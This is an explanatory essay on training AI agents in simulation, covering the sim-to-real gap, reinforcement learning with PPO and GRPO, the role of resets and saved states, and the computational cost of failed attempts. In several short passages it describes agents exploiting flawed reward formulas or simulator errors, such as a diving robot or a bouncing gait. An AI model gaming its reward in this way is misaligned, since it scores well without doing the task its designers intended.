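# Training AI Agents in Simulated Worlds: Resets, Retries and the Limits of Transfer to Reality

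## What the proposal claims and the terms it needs

Training in simulation means letting a machine practise in a computer program that stands in for the world. For example, a robot can learn to walk in a program that calculates how its legs and body would move and how its feet would meet the floor. When the simulated robot falls, the program resets it to a standing position and it tries again. Nothing breaks, and nobody has to pick the robot up. Engineers can run thousands of copies side by side, faster than real time, and then load the result into a physical machine. Roboticists have worked this way since the 1990s, and many recent walking robots and racing drones learned their skills in simulation.

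A larger idea has grown up around the method. Children and young animals become competent at a great many things by spending years in a body, among objects and other individuals. If a program could supply experience of that kind, and supply it quickly, a machine might go through the equivalent of a childhood in very little time. As an argument, the proposal runs like this:

1. Broad competence in animals and people comes from long embodied experience, meaning years of continuous activity of their own bodies in the world.
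2. A simulator can supply such experience.
3. It can do so faster than the world does, to many copies at once, and with a free return to the start after every failure.
4. So an artificial agent could gain a childhood's worth of experience in days.

This argument is a reconstruction, because researchers tend to assert one or two of the steps and leave the rest implied. Each later section tests one step, and some steps are more secure than others. It is close to plain fact that simulators run fast and restart freely. It is much less obvious that they supply the kind of experience the argument requires, because a simulator can model floors and legs very well but cloth, mud or other people very badly. The conclusion also depends on what "a childhood's worth" means. If ten thousand copies of an agent each walk for an hour, together they walk for more than a year, but no copy has walked for longer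 than an hour. The writer Ted Chiang objects that experience cannot be shortened at all.

### A robot that learns to walk

The vocabulary is easiest to learn from a single case, so take a four-legged robot with a motor in each joint.

The robot is the *agent*, a system that observes an environment, acts in it, and is trained or judged on the results. Many times a second, it receives readings of its joint angles and body tilt and sends commands to its motors. The *policy* is the learned rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. In current work, this is usually a neural network. The policy's settings are more or less random at the start of training, so the robot twitches and falls over.

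*Reward* is a number that scores what happens. The engineer writes the formula, perhaps adding a point for every centimetre the agent moves forward and deducting points for a fall. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect to collect, usually counting later rewards a little less than sooner ones. The formula only approximates what the engineer wants. If it rewards forward motion and deducts too little for falling, the agent may score higher by diving forward than by stepping cautiously.

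An *attempt* (also called an "episode" or "rollout") is one run of the policy from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit. Here the robot starts on its feet, and the attempt ends when it reaches the far wall, falls, or runs out of its twenty seconds. A *reset* then puts the environment back into a chosen earlier or starting state, with no effort or penalty for the agent. A program does this by overwriting some numbers in memory, whereas in a laboratory somebody has to walk over, lift the robot and check it for damage. The program can also return the robot to the instant before it stumbled, with every limb moving exactly as it was, which nobody can do with a physical robot.

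The *simulator* is the program that computes what the agent would observe after each action. Engineers may write one by hand from the laws of mechanics, or fit one to recorded data. A hand-written simulator stores the position and speed of every part of the robot. At each small time step, it takes in the motor commands, calculates the forces and updates those positions and speeds. It therefore contains exact values, such as the slipperiness of the ground, that a physical robot can only estimate from its sensors. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey, models this by having the policy act on a *belief*, a probability distribution over possible states of the world that the agent updates from its past observations and actions. If the robot's feet have slipped twice in the last second, ice becomes more likely and a shorter step makes sense.

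### The reality gap and the performance gap

No simulator matches the world exactly, and people use the phrase "reality gap" loosely for everything that goes wrong as a result. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the *reality gap* from the *performance gap*. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and real environments in how things move, what the sensors report and how the motors respond. It exists before any training. For example, a simulated robot's legs may be perfectly rigid while the real ones bend under load. The performance gap is the difference between a particular policy's results in simulation and in reality. If a robot walks twenty metres in simulation and four in a real corridor, the performance gap is sixteen metres.

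A large reality gap does not necessarily produce a large performance gap. A robot that constantly corrects its gait may cope with carpet even if the simulator got the friction wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore argue that a simulator cannot copy the world exactly and does not need to, as long as the policy is robust to the differences.

A small error in the simulator can make a policy fail in reality if the policy has come to depend on that error. Training makes such dependence likely because it reinforces whatever behavior scores well. Suppose the simulator pushes a foot out of the floor slightly too hard whenever the foot sinks in. A bouncing gait that gains energy from this error will score very well, and training will reinforce it as readily as a gait that would work on a real floor. A real robot using the bouncing gait would fall down or hit somebody.

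A small performance gap does not mean that the robot works, since a policy that falls over immediately in both simulation and reality has a gap of zero. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, instead counted a controller as having crossed from simulation to reality if it did in reality what its designer wanted, whether or not the scores agreed. He conceded that this test can be somewhat subjective, but it is the one that most people with a robot to use would care about, and it is worth using alongside the more exact measure.

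Some writers define the reality gap more broadly. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, includes two more differences. The first is that training may not cover the situations, objects and tasks the robot will meet. The second is that the simulator may count something as a success that would fail in reality, such as inserting a part to the right depth when the part would not hold in a real fixture. Better simulated physics would fix neither problem. For a robot that only has to walk, an engineer can deal with both by adding stairs to the simulation and tightening the definition of a fall. Both look far more serious for anything like a childhood, because somebody would have to decide what the simulated world should contain and what counts as doing well in it.

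### Where the idea comes from

The idea of raising a machine instead of programming it goes back to the beginnings of the field. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty people might need fifty years to write, by hand, a program that could pass for a human in conversation. As a quicker method, he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He described an adult mind as the product of its state at birth, its education, and its other experience.

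Turing assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child, and he did not expect it to go any faster. He knew that computer parts already ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, but he treated this as a margin of safety against losses of speed elsewhere. He did hope to speed up the search for a good child program. He likened this search to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, and pointed out that an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause does not have to wait for a lucky mutation.

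He also had doubts about reward that bear directly on learning by retries. He argued that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of them. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. He also didn't think a body was essential. He cited Helen Keller as evidence that education can succeed without sight or hearing if teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions, and he was not much concerned about whether the machine had legs. The earliest version of the idea therefore included a childhood, but not a body or accelerated training.

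Both arrived with evolutionary robotics, which produces robot controllers by repeated variation and selection. A single evolutionary run involves hundreds of thousands of tests. Jakobi cites an experiment in which a Khepera, a small wheeled robot, took 65 hours (a hundred generations at 39 minutes each) to evolve the ability to avoid collisions. Somebody or something must also return the robot to its starting place after every test and keep it powered, and robots break under such heavy use. Simulation removes these problems and runs faster than real time. The third step of the argument, apart from the many parallel copies, was therefore already in print in 1997.

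The warnings are just as old. In the early 1990s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks cautioned that programs that worked on simulated robots would very probably fail on real ones. Maja Matarić and Dave Cliff, whose 1996 paper Jakobi set out to answer, worried that as robots and tasks grow more complicated, a simulation accurate enough to trust may become so slow to run and laborious to build that it saves no time.

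Instead of trying to copy the world, Jakobi modelled only the few interactions that a behaviour needs and varied everything else at random from trial to trial, so that no controller could succeed by relying on the rest. The controllers he evolved this way carried out a simple memory task on a Khepera robot and steered a second robot towards a triangle in preference to a square under very noisy conditions. The method succeeded, and its descendants are still in use. But it works by teaching the controller to ignore most of its simulated world, which suits a narrow task better than it suits giving an agent a rich childhood in simulation.

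According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report on a talk given that year, David Chalmers compared four routes to machines of more than human intelligence. He judged direct programming very hard and learning still hard, and thought that emulating a brain would not extend beyond the human level. Simulated evolution, he said, was "where my money is". It would run in an accelerated virtual environment, and he also considered it the safest route because people could watch the results from outside. In a 2022 essay, Jacob Cannell proposed raising agents in closed simulated worlds, without knowledge of the world outside, so that their developers could observe how they treat one another.

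Chalmers's proposal would speed up evolution rather than a childhood. Evolution works across generations and produces the initial state that Turing put first on his list. A childhood starts from that state and takes place within one life. Advocates of simulated experience often switch between the two, but an estimate of the time needed for one is of little use in estimating the other.

The proposal most closely resembles *embodied AI*, a research programme that Quanta Magazine's *By Exploring Virtual Worlds, AI Learns in New Ways* described as it stood in 2022. Fei-Fei Li had created ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that trained a generation of image-recognition programs. She then turned to agents that move about in simulated homes, reasoning that vision in animals always comes with a body that has to move and survive. Viviane Clay, a researcher in the same programme, came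 close to stating the proposal's first step when she said there was no proof of any intelligence that does not learn by interacting with the world. Language models, which learn mainly from text, have since made that claim harder to defend, although one can answer that people with bodies wrote the text. Roozbeh Mottaghi argued that simulation is faster. Learning by reward usually takes millions of iterations, which can mean years on a real robot, while thousands of simulated agents can train at once in slightly different rooms.

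Four years ago, agents without a satellite positioning signal or a compass reached a given point in an unfamiliar building 94% of the time. When the instruction was a sentence, such as one asking for the glasses on the bedroom nightstand, accuracy was 30% to 40%. Tasks that required handling objects were even further from being solved, because mistakes accumulate over a long sequence of actions. These figures are a poor guide to what agents can do now, but they show how far success on one simple task was from general competence in the same simulated homes.

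### Teaching a skill and replacing development

Two claims run together in much of this history, and the evidence for them is very different.

The modest claim, that simulation can teach particular skills that then work in reality, is true. Aljalbout and colleagues list four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain, two-legged walkers, arms that assemble parts, and small drones that beat human champions in races. Quanta Magazine mentions a four-legged robot that completed an hour-long hike in the Swiss Alps in the time a person takes. People can still reasonably disagree about which skills transfer and what the transfer requires.

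The ambitious claim is that simulated experience can replace development as a whole. The successes above lend it little support, because in each of them an engineer chose the task and decided what the simulator had to contain. A simulator for walking, for example, needs legs and ground but no other people. A child's abilities, by contrast, accumulate in one learner without anyone listing the tasks in advance. She walks over to a thing because she wants it and asks for it if she can't reach.

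The ambitious claim also assumes something that the four steps leave out, which is that the agent starts out able to learn what it needs from the surroundings a simulator provides. What it learns depends on its initial state, including any equivalent of a child's curiosity and interest in other people. A chess program, for example, would still only play chess after ten years in a house full of toys and relatives.

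A Quanta Magazine article ends by describing embodied agents as "learning more like us", and it reports some evidence for this. Networks trained by acting had fewer artificial neurons active at a time, and in one comparison they matched activity in a mouse's visual cortex better than networks trained on static images did. But Grace Lindsay, who led that comparison, warned that the embodied networks were not necessarily better. The two kinds of network had learned completely different tasks, which might by itself explain the difference.

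Even so, the ambitious claim is not absurd. Someone who accepts it can say that development consists only of a very large number of skills, and that engineers are working through them. The dispute is then about whether skills learned separately, each under its own reward, combine into the competence that lets a child deal with a situation nobody trained her for, and about how much of what children learn could be written down as a reward.

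## How an agent learns from resets and retries

Both claims depend on the same training loop, which researchers call *reinforcement learning*.

### One round of training

Take the four-legged robot again, early in training, when it mostly falls over. One round goes like this:

1. The program starts, say, 4,096 copies of the robot on their feet.
2. Every copy runs the same policy for a short stretch, say 24 steps. The policy outputs probabilities instead of one fixed command, so two copies in the same position may try different things. The program records what each copy observed and did and what reward followed, which comes to 98,304 steps of experience.
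3. For each action, the program estimates whether it led to more reward than the policy usually collects from that position.
4. It adjusts the policy to make the better-than-expected actions more probable and the worse ones less so.
5. Copies that have fallen or run out of time go back to the start, the others carry on from where they are, and the next round begins with the new policy.

In symbols, the expected total reward that training tries to raise is:

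$$J(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the adjustable settings of the neural network and π_θ for the policy they produce. At step t the environment is in state s_t, and the agent takes action a_t and then receives reward r. H is the maximum number of steps in an attempt. The discount γ is slightly below 1. At 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. 𝔼 means the average over all the attempts the policy might produce.

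The *policy gradient* is the direction in which to change θ so that J goes up:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}\,A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

The last factor is the change in settings that would make action a_t more probable in state s_t. The *advantage*, A, is the reward the agent can expect after taking that action minus the reward it can expect from that state on average. Suppose the robot usually collects five points after a stumble, but this time it sticks out a leg and collects eight. The estimated advantage is +3, and the update makes sticking out a leg more probable in similar stumbles. A negative advantage makes the action less probable. One success might be luck, so the program averages over thousands of copies. Most programs drop the γ^t at the front of this second formula.

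To use the formula, the agent only has to try actions and see what reward follows. It doesn't have to know any physics, but learning this way takes many attempts.

The recorded experience describes the old policy, however, and a large change to the policy can make it useless as a guide and ruin a gait that was starting to work. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, deals with this by limiting how much the policy can gain from moving away from its predecessor. Jia, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *UniLab*, describe it as the practical default for much large-scale robot training. PPO computes the ratio w_t between an action's probability under the new policy and under the old one, and then maximizes:

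$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(w_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\right)\right]$$

The clip function holds the ratio between 1−ε and 1+ε. *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used an ε of 0.2 to train simulated robot arms. With that value, raising the probability of a good action from 10% improves the training objective only until it reaches 12%, and lowering the probability of a bad action from 10% improves it only until it reaches 8%. The policy can still move past these limits. PPO also trains a second network, the *value function*, to predict how much reward will follow from each state, and uses these predictions to estimate the advantage.

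### Several attempts at one task

Language models go through nearly the same loop. The action is the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an attempt is a whole answer or, for an agent that uses a computer, a whole session of commands and replies. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without the value function. It has the model attempt the same task several times and scores the attempts against each other:

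$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a model tries eight times to repair a faulty program. Two repairs pass the tests and earn one point each, and the other six earn zero. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. GRPO applies an attempt's advantage to every token in it, useful or not, and then makes a clipped update like PPO's. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

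The comparison is fair only because all eight attempts start from the same instructions and identical copies of the files. GRPO therefore relies more on resets than PPO, whose value function can account for differences in where attempts start. A physical robot with a single wine glass might break it on the first attempt and be unable to try again.

### Three kinds of access

How much an agent can retry depends on what its environment allows:

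- *One continuing life.* The agent starts once, and every later action begins from wherever the last one left things.
- *Resets to a starting state.* After each attempt, the environment goes back to a standard beginning, or to one drawn at random from a standard set.
- *Resets to any saved state.* The agent can return to any situation it has already been in and try something else.

Theorists also study a stronger form of the last kind, a *generative model*, which samples what happens next for any state and action, including states the agent has never reached.

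A real robot's experience runs on continuously unless a person or machine resets its surroundings, and they can put objects back only roughly where they were. Video games offer restarts, and a game running on the researcher's own computer usually offers saved states too, unlike an online match against strangers. A software sandbox is a computer sealed off to keep an agent's work from affecting anything else. It can normally be rolled back to a snapshot, though this can't undo effects outside the sandbox, such as a sent email. Physics simulators allow restarts and saved states, and they come close to a generative model because they can start from any requested state that makes physical sense.

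Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) place the first two kinds on one scale in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, by how often resets happen. Standard training provides a reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, typically a few seconds to a few minutes of robot time. Sharma and colleagues think it might be reasonable to have a person help a real robot every few hours or days, or every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps.

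### What theory proves about resets

A toy example shows how the stronger kinds of access help. A lock has twenty stages with two buttons at each. The correct button leads to the next stage and the other to a dead end, and the only reward comes after the last stage.

An agent that cannot reset fails permanently at its first wrong press. An agent that can return to the start but presses at random will open the lock about once in a million attempts. If it remembers which buttons failed, it will fail at most twenty times, but after each failure it must repeat the stages it has already solved. With saved states, it avoids that repetition and needs at most forty presses. With a generative model, it would also need forty, but could test the stages in any order.

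When an agent can recognize every state it has met, exploring intelligently from the starting state achieves most of what is possible. Saved states matter more when it can't, for example because it sees the world through a camera and no two images are identical. It then has to generalize, estimating the value of new states from those it has seen.

Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) prove in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* that saved states help an agent tell a bad prediction from bad luck. Suppose an agent predicts ten points from pulling a lever that gives zero or twenty with equal probability. The prediction is correct on average, but every pull misses it by ten, so a single pull can't show whether the prediction is wrong. An agent that can return to the moment before the pull can repeat it a hundred times and compare the average with its prediction.

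The algorithm uses this trick to learn from a manageable number of attempts under two conditions. The true value function must be among the candidates the agent considers, and the environment must satisfy *coverability*, which roughly means that a single spread of situations gives reasonable weight to everything any policy could reach. Earlier guarantees for learning without saved states needed considerably stronger assumptions about the candidates. Under the new guarantee, an agent can provably cope with irrelevant activity in what it observes, such as traffic passing behind the objects it is handling.

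The algorithm needs few attempts but an impractical amount of computation. Mhammedi and colleagues also provide a faster version, but it needs stronger assumptions. They don't prove that an agent without saved states must fail. Go-Explore provides some practical evidence that saved states help. The program used them to beat other agents by a wide margin at the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The finished policy does not need the saved states, so in principle it could run on a real robot, but the theorem guarantees nothing outside the simulator.

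### What resets distort

Resets determine where an agent practices. Sharma and colleagues compared the positions that simulated agents visited with and without frequent resets, and found that resets kept them close to the starting positions and the goals. A real robot that works all day will end up in positions farther from both. Engineers can overcorrect by starting attempts from random poses, some of which are impossible for a real robot, such as one with its hand halfway through a drawer.

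Still, varied starting states can help. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) describes OmniReset, a system that makes its simulated starting states as diverse as possible. Its policies worked on real hardware with no further training and were good at retrying after a failure. Telrandhe and Sharma also saw the effect of too little variety in a small test on their own robot arm. Their policy for placing a cube in a tray succeeded the first time it ran alone, then failed five times out of five when each attempt began where the last had ended. Every demonstration it had learned from began in the same home pose, and moving the arm back to that pose between attempts removed the problem.

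Resets can also remove the need to recover from mistakes. Most programs that train robots to navigate end the attempt at the first collision, so the agent gets little practice in the difficult spot where it crashed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, penalized each collision but reset the scene only after the second. Success in an unfamiliar simulated building rose from 74% to 80%, with any collision during the test counting as failure. This modest gain comes more from extra practice near obstacles than from learning to recover, because the program deliberately excluded the first collision-free step after each crash from its training data.

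The most worrying distortion is that resets remove the lasting consequences of irreversible harm. Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise wrecks the robot, or a slow route that succeeds 85% of the time and otherwise just makes it late. If each delivery earns one point and each attempt starts with an intact robot, training will favour the fast route. Without resets, a robot taking the fast route completes nine deliveries on average before it is wrecked, while one taking the slow route keeps delivering. An engineer can add a penalty for wrecking the robot, but the right penalty depends on everything the robot would otherwise have done, which is hard to estimate even for deliveries.

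Resetting all the copies at the same moment also distorts learning. Suppose that stacking a cube takes 100 steps and the program updates the policy every 25. The first update then uses data only from arms reaching for the cube, and the next three use data only from later parts of the task, before all the copies restart together. The policy tends to forget one part while it learns another. Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025), in *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, fixed this by starting the copies at different points in the task, so that every update uses data from a mixture of parts.

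When the agent was updated every four steps, staggering the resets raised the final reward on cube stacking from 0.47 to 0.70, but the two methods were about level with updates every sixteen steps or more. With staggering, training also kept getting faster beyond 6,000 copies, while the ordinary method stopped improving at about 1,000. Staggering made little difference on a humanoid walking task, probably because the robots fell at unpredictable times, so their resets were already spread out.

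### Learning without resets

Simply giving the agent one continuing life in training too can fail even when nothing can break. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trained a simulated agent to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Without resets, the agent eventually caught the ball, then kept it in the cup to collect maximum reward and never learned to catch it reliably from below.

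One solution is to train two policies. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy then tries to bring everything back to the start. Before each forward action, the reset policy's value function estimates how well it could still get back afterwards. If the estimate is too low, the program cancels the action and switches to the reset policy. A person steps in only when the reset policy has failed a set number of times.

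On a task where an arm pushes a puck, this method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training to reach the same reward. For a two-legged runner on a clifftop, it needed about a tenth as many and earned more reward. These experiments were all in simulation, where manual resets were counted but nobody had to do them by hand. The agent also still has to fall a few times before it can predict that falling is bad.

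Sharma and colleagues later tested several such methods on harder simulated tasks, with a reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. Their table of final scores includes these three tasks, where 1 is perfect:

| Training method | Move a mug | Close a door | Insert a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, rare resets | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Forward and reset policies | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| VaPRL (chooses its own practice starting points) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
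| Ordinary training, frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The methods work on the easier tasks but fail completely on the peg task. Where they work, the policies they produce are more robust. When Sharma and colleagues started the mug task from positions all over the table, the policy trained with frequent resets lost 37% of its performance, compared with 14% for forward and reset policies and 2% for VaPRL.

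Learning by trial and error gets much harder when mistakes are permanent. If an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of getting irretrievably stuck at each step, it has a 37% chance of still being free after 10,000 steps and almost none after 100,000. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) built simulated tasks in which they could adjust how easily an agent gets stuck. In one task, an arm pushes an object around a table. As they moved the targets closer to the edge, agents trained without resets went from losing the object in 10% of test runs to losing it in 95%, while agents trained with resets never lost it. Adding a shelf to catch falling objects brought the losses to zero, so they happened because the fall was permanent, not because the task was difficult. Agents trained with resets had learned to keep the object on the table because they could drop it during training and try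 again.

This arithmetic doesn't apply if an agent learns to avoid the trap before getting stuck in it. One method that plans with a learned model did so on a simpler navigation task, although it often got stuck while exploring.

More recently, Wu and colleagues tested the need for resets with *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, and that have already learned from many recorded demonstrations. Despite this training, the models still needed frequent resets. With a reset after every task, two such models reached 65% success in simulation. Success fell to 37% and 25% with a reset every four tasks, and to 0% and 2% with one every 32 tasks. Objects gradually drifted out of reach, leaving the models nothing to learn from.

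Resetting the scene whenever an object had fallen or moved out of reach worked best, raising one model's score from 14% to 64%. Training the model to tidy up after itself did no better than occasional resets on a fixed schedule. The check that triggers the more effective resets reads object positions directly from the simulator, but a real robot would have to work them out from its cameras.

Fewer resets also had a benefit, as they had for Sharma and colleagues. When the arm returned to a standard pose between tasks, models trained with a scene reset every four tasks did better in untidy scenes than those trained with one after every task. With overlapping objects, one model scored 64% instead of 55%, and the other 59% instead of 55%. The models trained with fewer resets were also better at carrying out several tasks in a row. This suggests resetting often enough to keep the agent learning,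 but not so often that it only sees a tidy table.

On physical robots, most of the effort goes into automating the reset. Telrandhe and Sharma cite a 2021 project by Abhishek Gupta and colleagues that trained a robot hand for over 60 hours without human resets by choosing tasks that undo one another. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) uses a vision-language model to run the practice loop, and describes an earlier system in which a second robot resets the scene for a humanoid. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents write the reset routine themselves. For a task that involves plugging a graphics card into a motherboard, the routine locates the card, pulls it out and returns it to a waiting position.

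## What the failed attempts cost

A reset makes a failure harmless, but a computer still has to run the attempt. The number of attempts an agent needs depends mainly on how often it succeeds by luck before it has learned anything.

### The price of a first success

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the others, and let N be the average number of attempts up to and including the first success. The agent always makes one attempt. With probability 1−p it fails and is back where it began, with N attempts still to go on average:

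$$N = 1 + (1-p)N \quad\Rightarrow\quad N=\frac{1}{p}$$

A policy that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs, on average, a thousand attempts to get its first success. It has a 37% chance of failing every one of the first thousand, and it needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

This is practical for short tasks, but p shrinks very quickly as tasks get longer. If the twenty-stage lock now has four buttons at each stage and doesn't show whether any press was right until all twenty are done, a random sequence opens it with probability (1/4)²⁰. The agent therefore needs about 1.1 trillion attempts, which take about 700,000 simulated years at twenty seconds each. If 4,096 copies of the agent each ran a thousand times faster than real time, they would finish in about two months. With five more stages, they would need about 170 years. Running four million times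 as many attempts per day lets the agent handle only eleven more stages in the same time.

Now suppose the lock clicks after every correct press, and the agent can save its position and return to it. Each stage takes four random presses on average, so the whole lock takes about eighty.

Most of this improvement comes from the click. An agent that hears the click but has to start again after each mistake can repeat the presses it knows are right and open the lock after about 650 presses. An agent that can save its position but hears no click gains almost nothing, because it has no reason to prefer one saved position over another. It has four after one stage, sixteen after two, and 1.1 trillion by the end. Saved states are only useful if something indicates progress, such as a sound, a score, or a rule written by an engineer.

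### When a whole group fails

The same arithmetic affects language models trained with GRPO, which scores several attempts at one task against each other. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and makes sixteen attempts per group. The chance that a group contains at least one success is:

$$1-0.999^{16}\approx 0.016$$

In the other 98.4% of groups, every attempt fails, and the model learns nothing from them under an all-or-nothing reward. The model makes about a thousand attempts, or 63 groups, for each group it learns from. A single success in a group of sixteen has an advantage of about +3.9, which strongly reinforces whatever the model happened to do in that attempt.

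Models often fail every attempt at a problem. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, gave a small language model 32 attempts at each problem in a mathematics training set, and it found a correct answer to fewer than half. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems on which every attempt fails the "dead zone".

The usual response is to discard the useless groups. *DAPO* (2025) samples extra problems and drops those on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, so that each remaining problem contributes to the update. This reaches the same performance in fewer updates, but generating the discarded attempts still takes computation. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) tries to avoid that computation by predicting how hard each problem is and skipping the unpromising ones before the model attempts them.

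*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) works out how many attempts a model needs, on average, before it has at least one success and one failure on the same problem:

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-1$$

A model that succeeds half the time needs three attempts on average to produce both a success and a failure. The average rises to about a thousand if the model succeeds, or fails, only once in a thousand attempts. Training takes the least computation on tasks of medium difficulty, so filtering saves computation partly by dropping the hardest problems, which may be the ones the engineer most wants the model to solve.

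### Paying for partial progress

All the ways of shortening the search bring in knowledge from outside the loop. The most direct is a *shaped reward*, which rewards the agent for partial progress, so the engineer has to know what progress looks like. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a household robot trying to reach a coffee machine. If the robot is rewarded only on arrival, it may never find the reward. If it is rewarded for getting closer, it may head into a dead end near the machine or knock over furniture on the way.

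A *curriculum* gives the agent easier tasks first, and someone has to judge which easy tasks lead to the hard one. Qu and colleagues tested a simple version by training a model on 256 hard mathematics problems mixed with 256 easier ones. The mixture helped at first, but the model could eventually solve fewer of the hard problems than when it trained on them alone. Training kept improving its answers to problems it could already solve, which held back progress on the others. This is one result with one small model, and a curriculum whose steps build on one another more closely might do better.

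### Starting closer to the goal

Salimans and Chen (2018) built such a curriculum from saved states in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*. To reach the first key in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to climb down a ladder, cross to a rope, climb down another ladder, jump over a skull and climb up a third ladder. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

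Salimans and Chen recorded one successful game of about fifteen minutes, using a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes. Training began near the end of the recording, where the agent had little left to do. Whenever at least 20% of attempts matched the recorded score from that point on, the program moved the starting point a little earlier. So the agent always faced a short unfamiliar stretch followed by a part of the game it could already play.

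The first test of the idea was a simple task much like the lock, in which one of two actions leads forward and the other off a cliff. The time needed grew exponentially with the number of stages when the agent started from the beginning, but only with the square of that number when it started from the demonstration.

On the real game, the agent scored 74,500 against the demonstration's 71,500, beating every previously published result. It also took advantage of a key that reappears after a while, which Salimans and Chen hadn't known about. But training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors and used about 50 billion frames. At sixty frames a second, that is at least 26 years of play to learn a game lasting a quarter of an hour. When the game randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, its average score fell to about 10,000. The method worked much less well on two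 other games, *Gravitar* and *Pitfall*.

Go-Explore, the program that Ecoffet and colleagues built, needs no demonstration because it finds its own. It works like this:

1. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, each with a saved state and the best sequence of actions found so far for getting there.
2. It chooses one, favouring those it has explored less, and loads the saved state.
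3. It takes random actions from there, a hundred at a time in the video games.
4. It adds any new kind of situation to the archive, and replaces an old entry if it has found a better way of getting there.
5. After many rounds, it takes the best sequences and trains a policy on them by Salimans and Chen's method, with some randomness added so that the policy can't simply memorize them.

The program needs a rule for what counts as a new kind of situation, because counting every frame would fill the archive with near-duplicates. For most of the games, Go-Explore shrinks the screen to a small, coarse grey image and treats frames that produce the same image as one situation. This rule replaces the click and requires no knowledge of the particular game.

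On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the finished policies averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier program and 4,753 for an average person. On *Pitfall*, the policies averaged 6,954, slightly above the human average, while earlier programs had scored nothing under the same rules. Ecoffet and colleagues then gave the program key facts about *Montezuma's Revenge*, namely the room, the player's position, the level and the keys. With this information, the average rose about fortyfold to 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million.

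On most of the games, Go-Explore used 2 billion frames to find good sequences of actions and another 10 billion to turn them into a policy that could cope with randomness. Someone who needed a sequence only once could skip the second step, but a robot could not, because it has to cope with randomness.

Ecoffet and colleagues also ran tests with a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The arm earned a reward only when the object reached the correct shelf. Ordinary PPO ran for a billion frames without finding any reward. A version that earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations did no better, and never learned to grasp the object reliably. Go-Explore found successful sequences for all four shelves within 20 million frames, and 198 of its 200 training runs produced a reliable policy.

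In this case the archive recorded the position of the gripper, whether it was touching or holding the object, and how far the door and latch had moved. Ecoffet and colleagues chose these facts and read them directly from the simulator. The experiment is good evidence that saved states can rescue a search that would otherwise fail. It is weaker evidence that an agent could direct its own early learning, because the researchers had already worked out which facts about the shelves mattered.

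Go-Explore can also work without saved states by training a policy to return to the chosen situation. This takes longer, but the policy learns general skills. By the end of training, exploring with the policy found about four times as many new situations as taking random actions.

The same approach works on text. Qu and colleagues gave their model the opening of a human-written solution to a hard problem and told it to continue from there. With this hint, the model succeeded on some attempts at many problems it had always failed, and what it learned carried over to the same problems without the hint. It could solve about 10% more of the hard problems than after standard training. Its single-attempt success rate on a set of competition problems rose from 48% before training to 58% after. *Max Out GRPO Signal* adjusts the length of the hint, since a longer one usually makes success more likely.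 Both methods need a solution that somebody has already written.

### Starting with a better guess

Using a *pretrained model*, which has already learned from a large body of text or recordings, reduces the number of attempts needed more than any of these methods. In the silent lock example, an agent that picks the right button 25% of the time at each stage needs 1.1 trillion attempts. If earlier learning raises that rate to 50%, the agent needs about a million attempts, and at 90% it needs eight.

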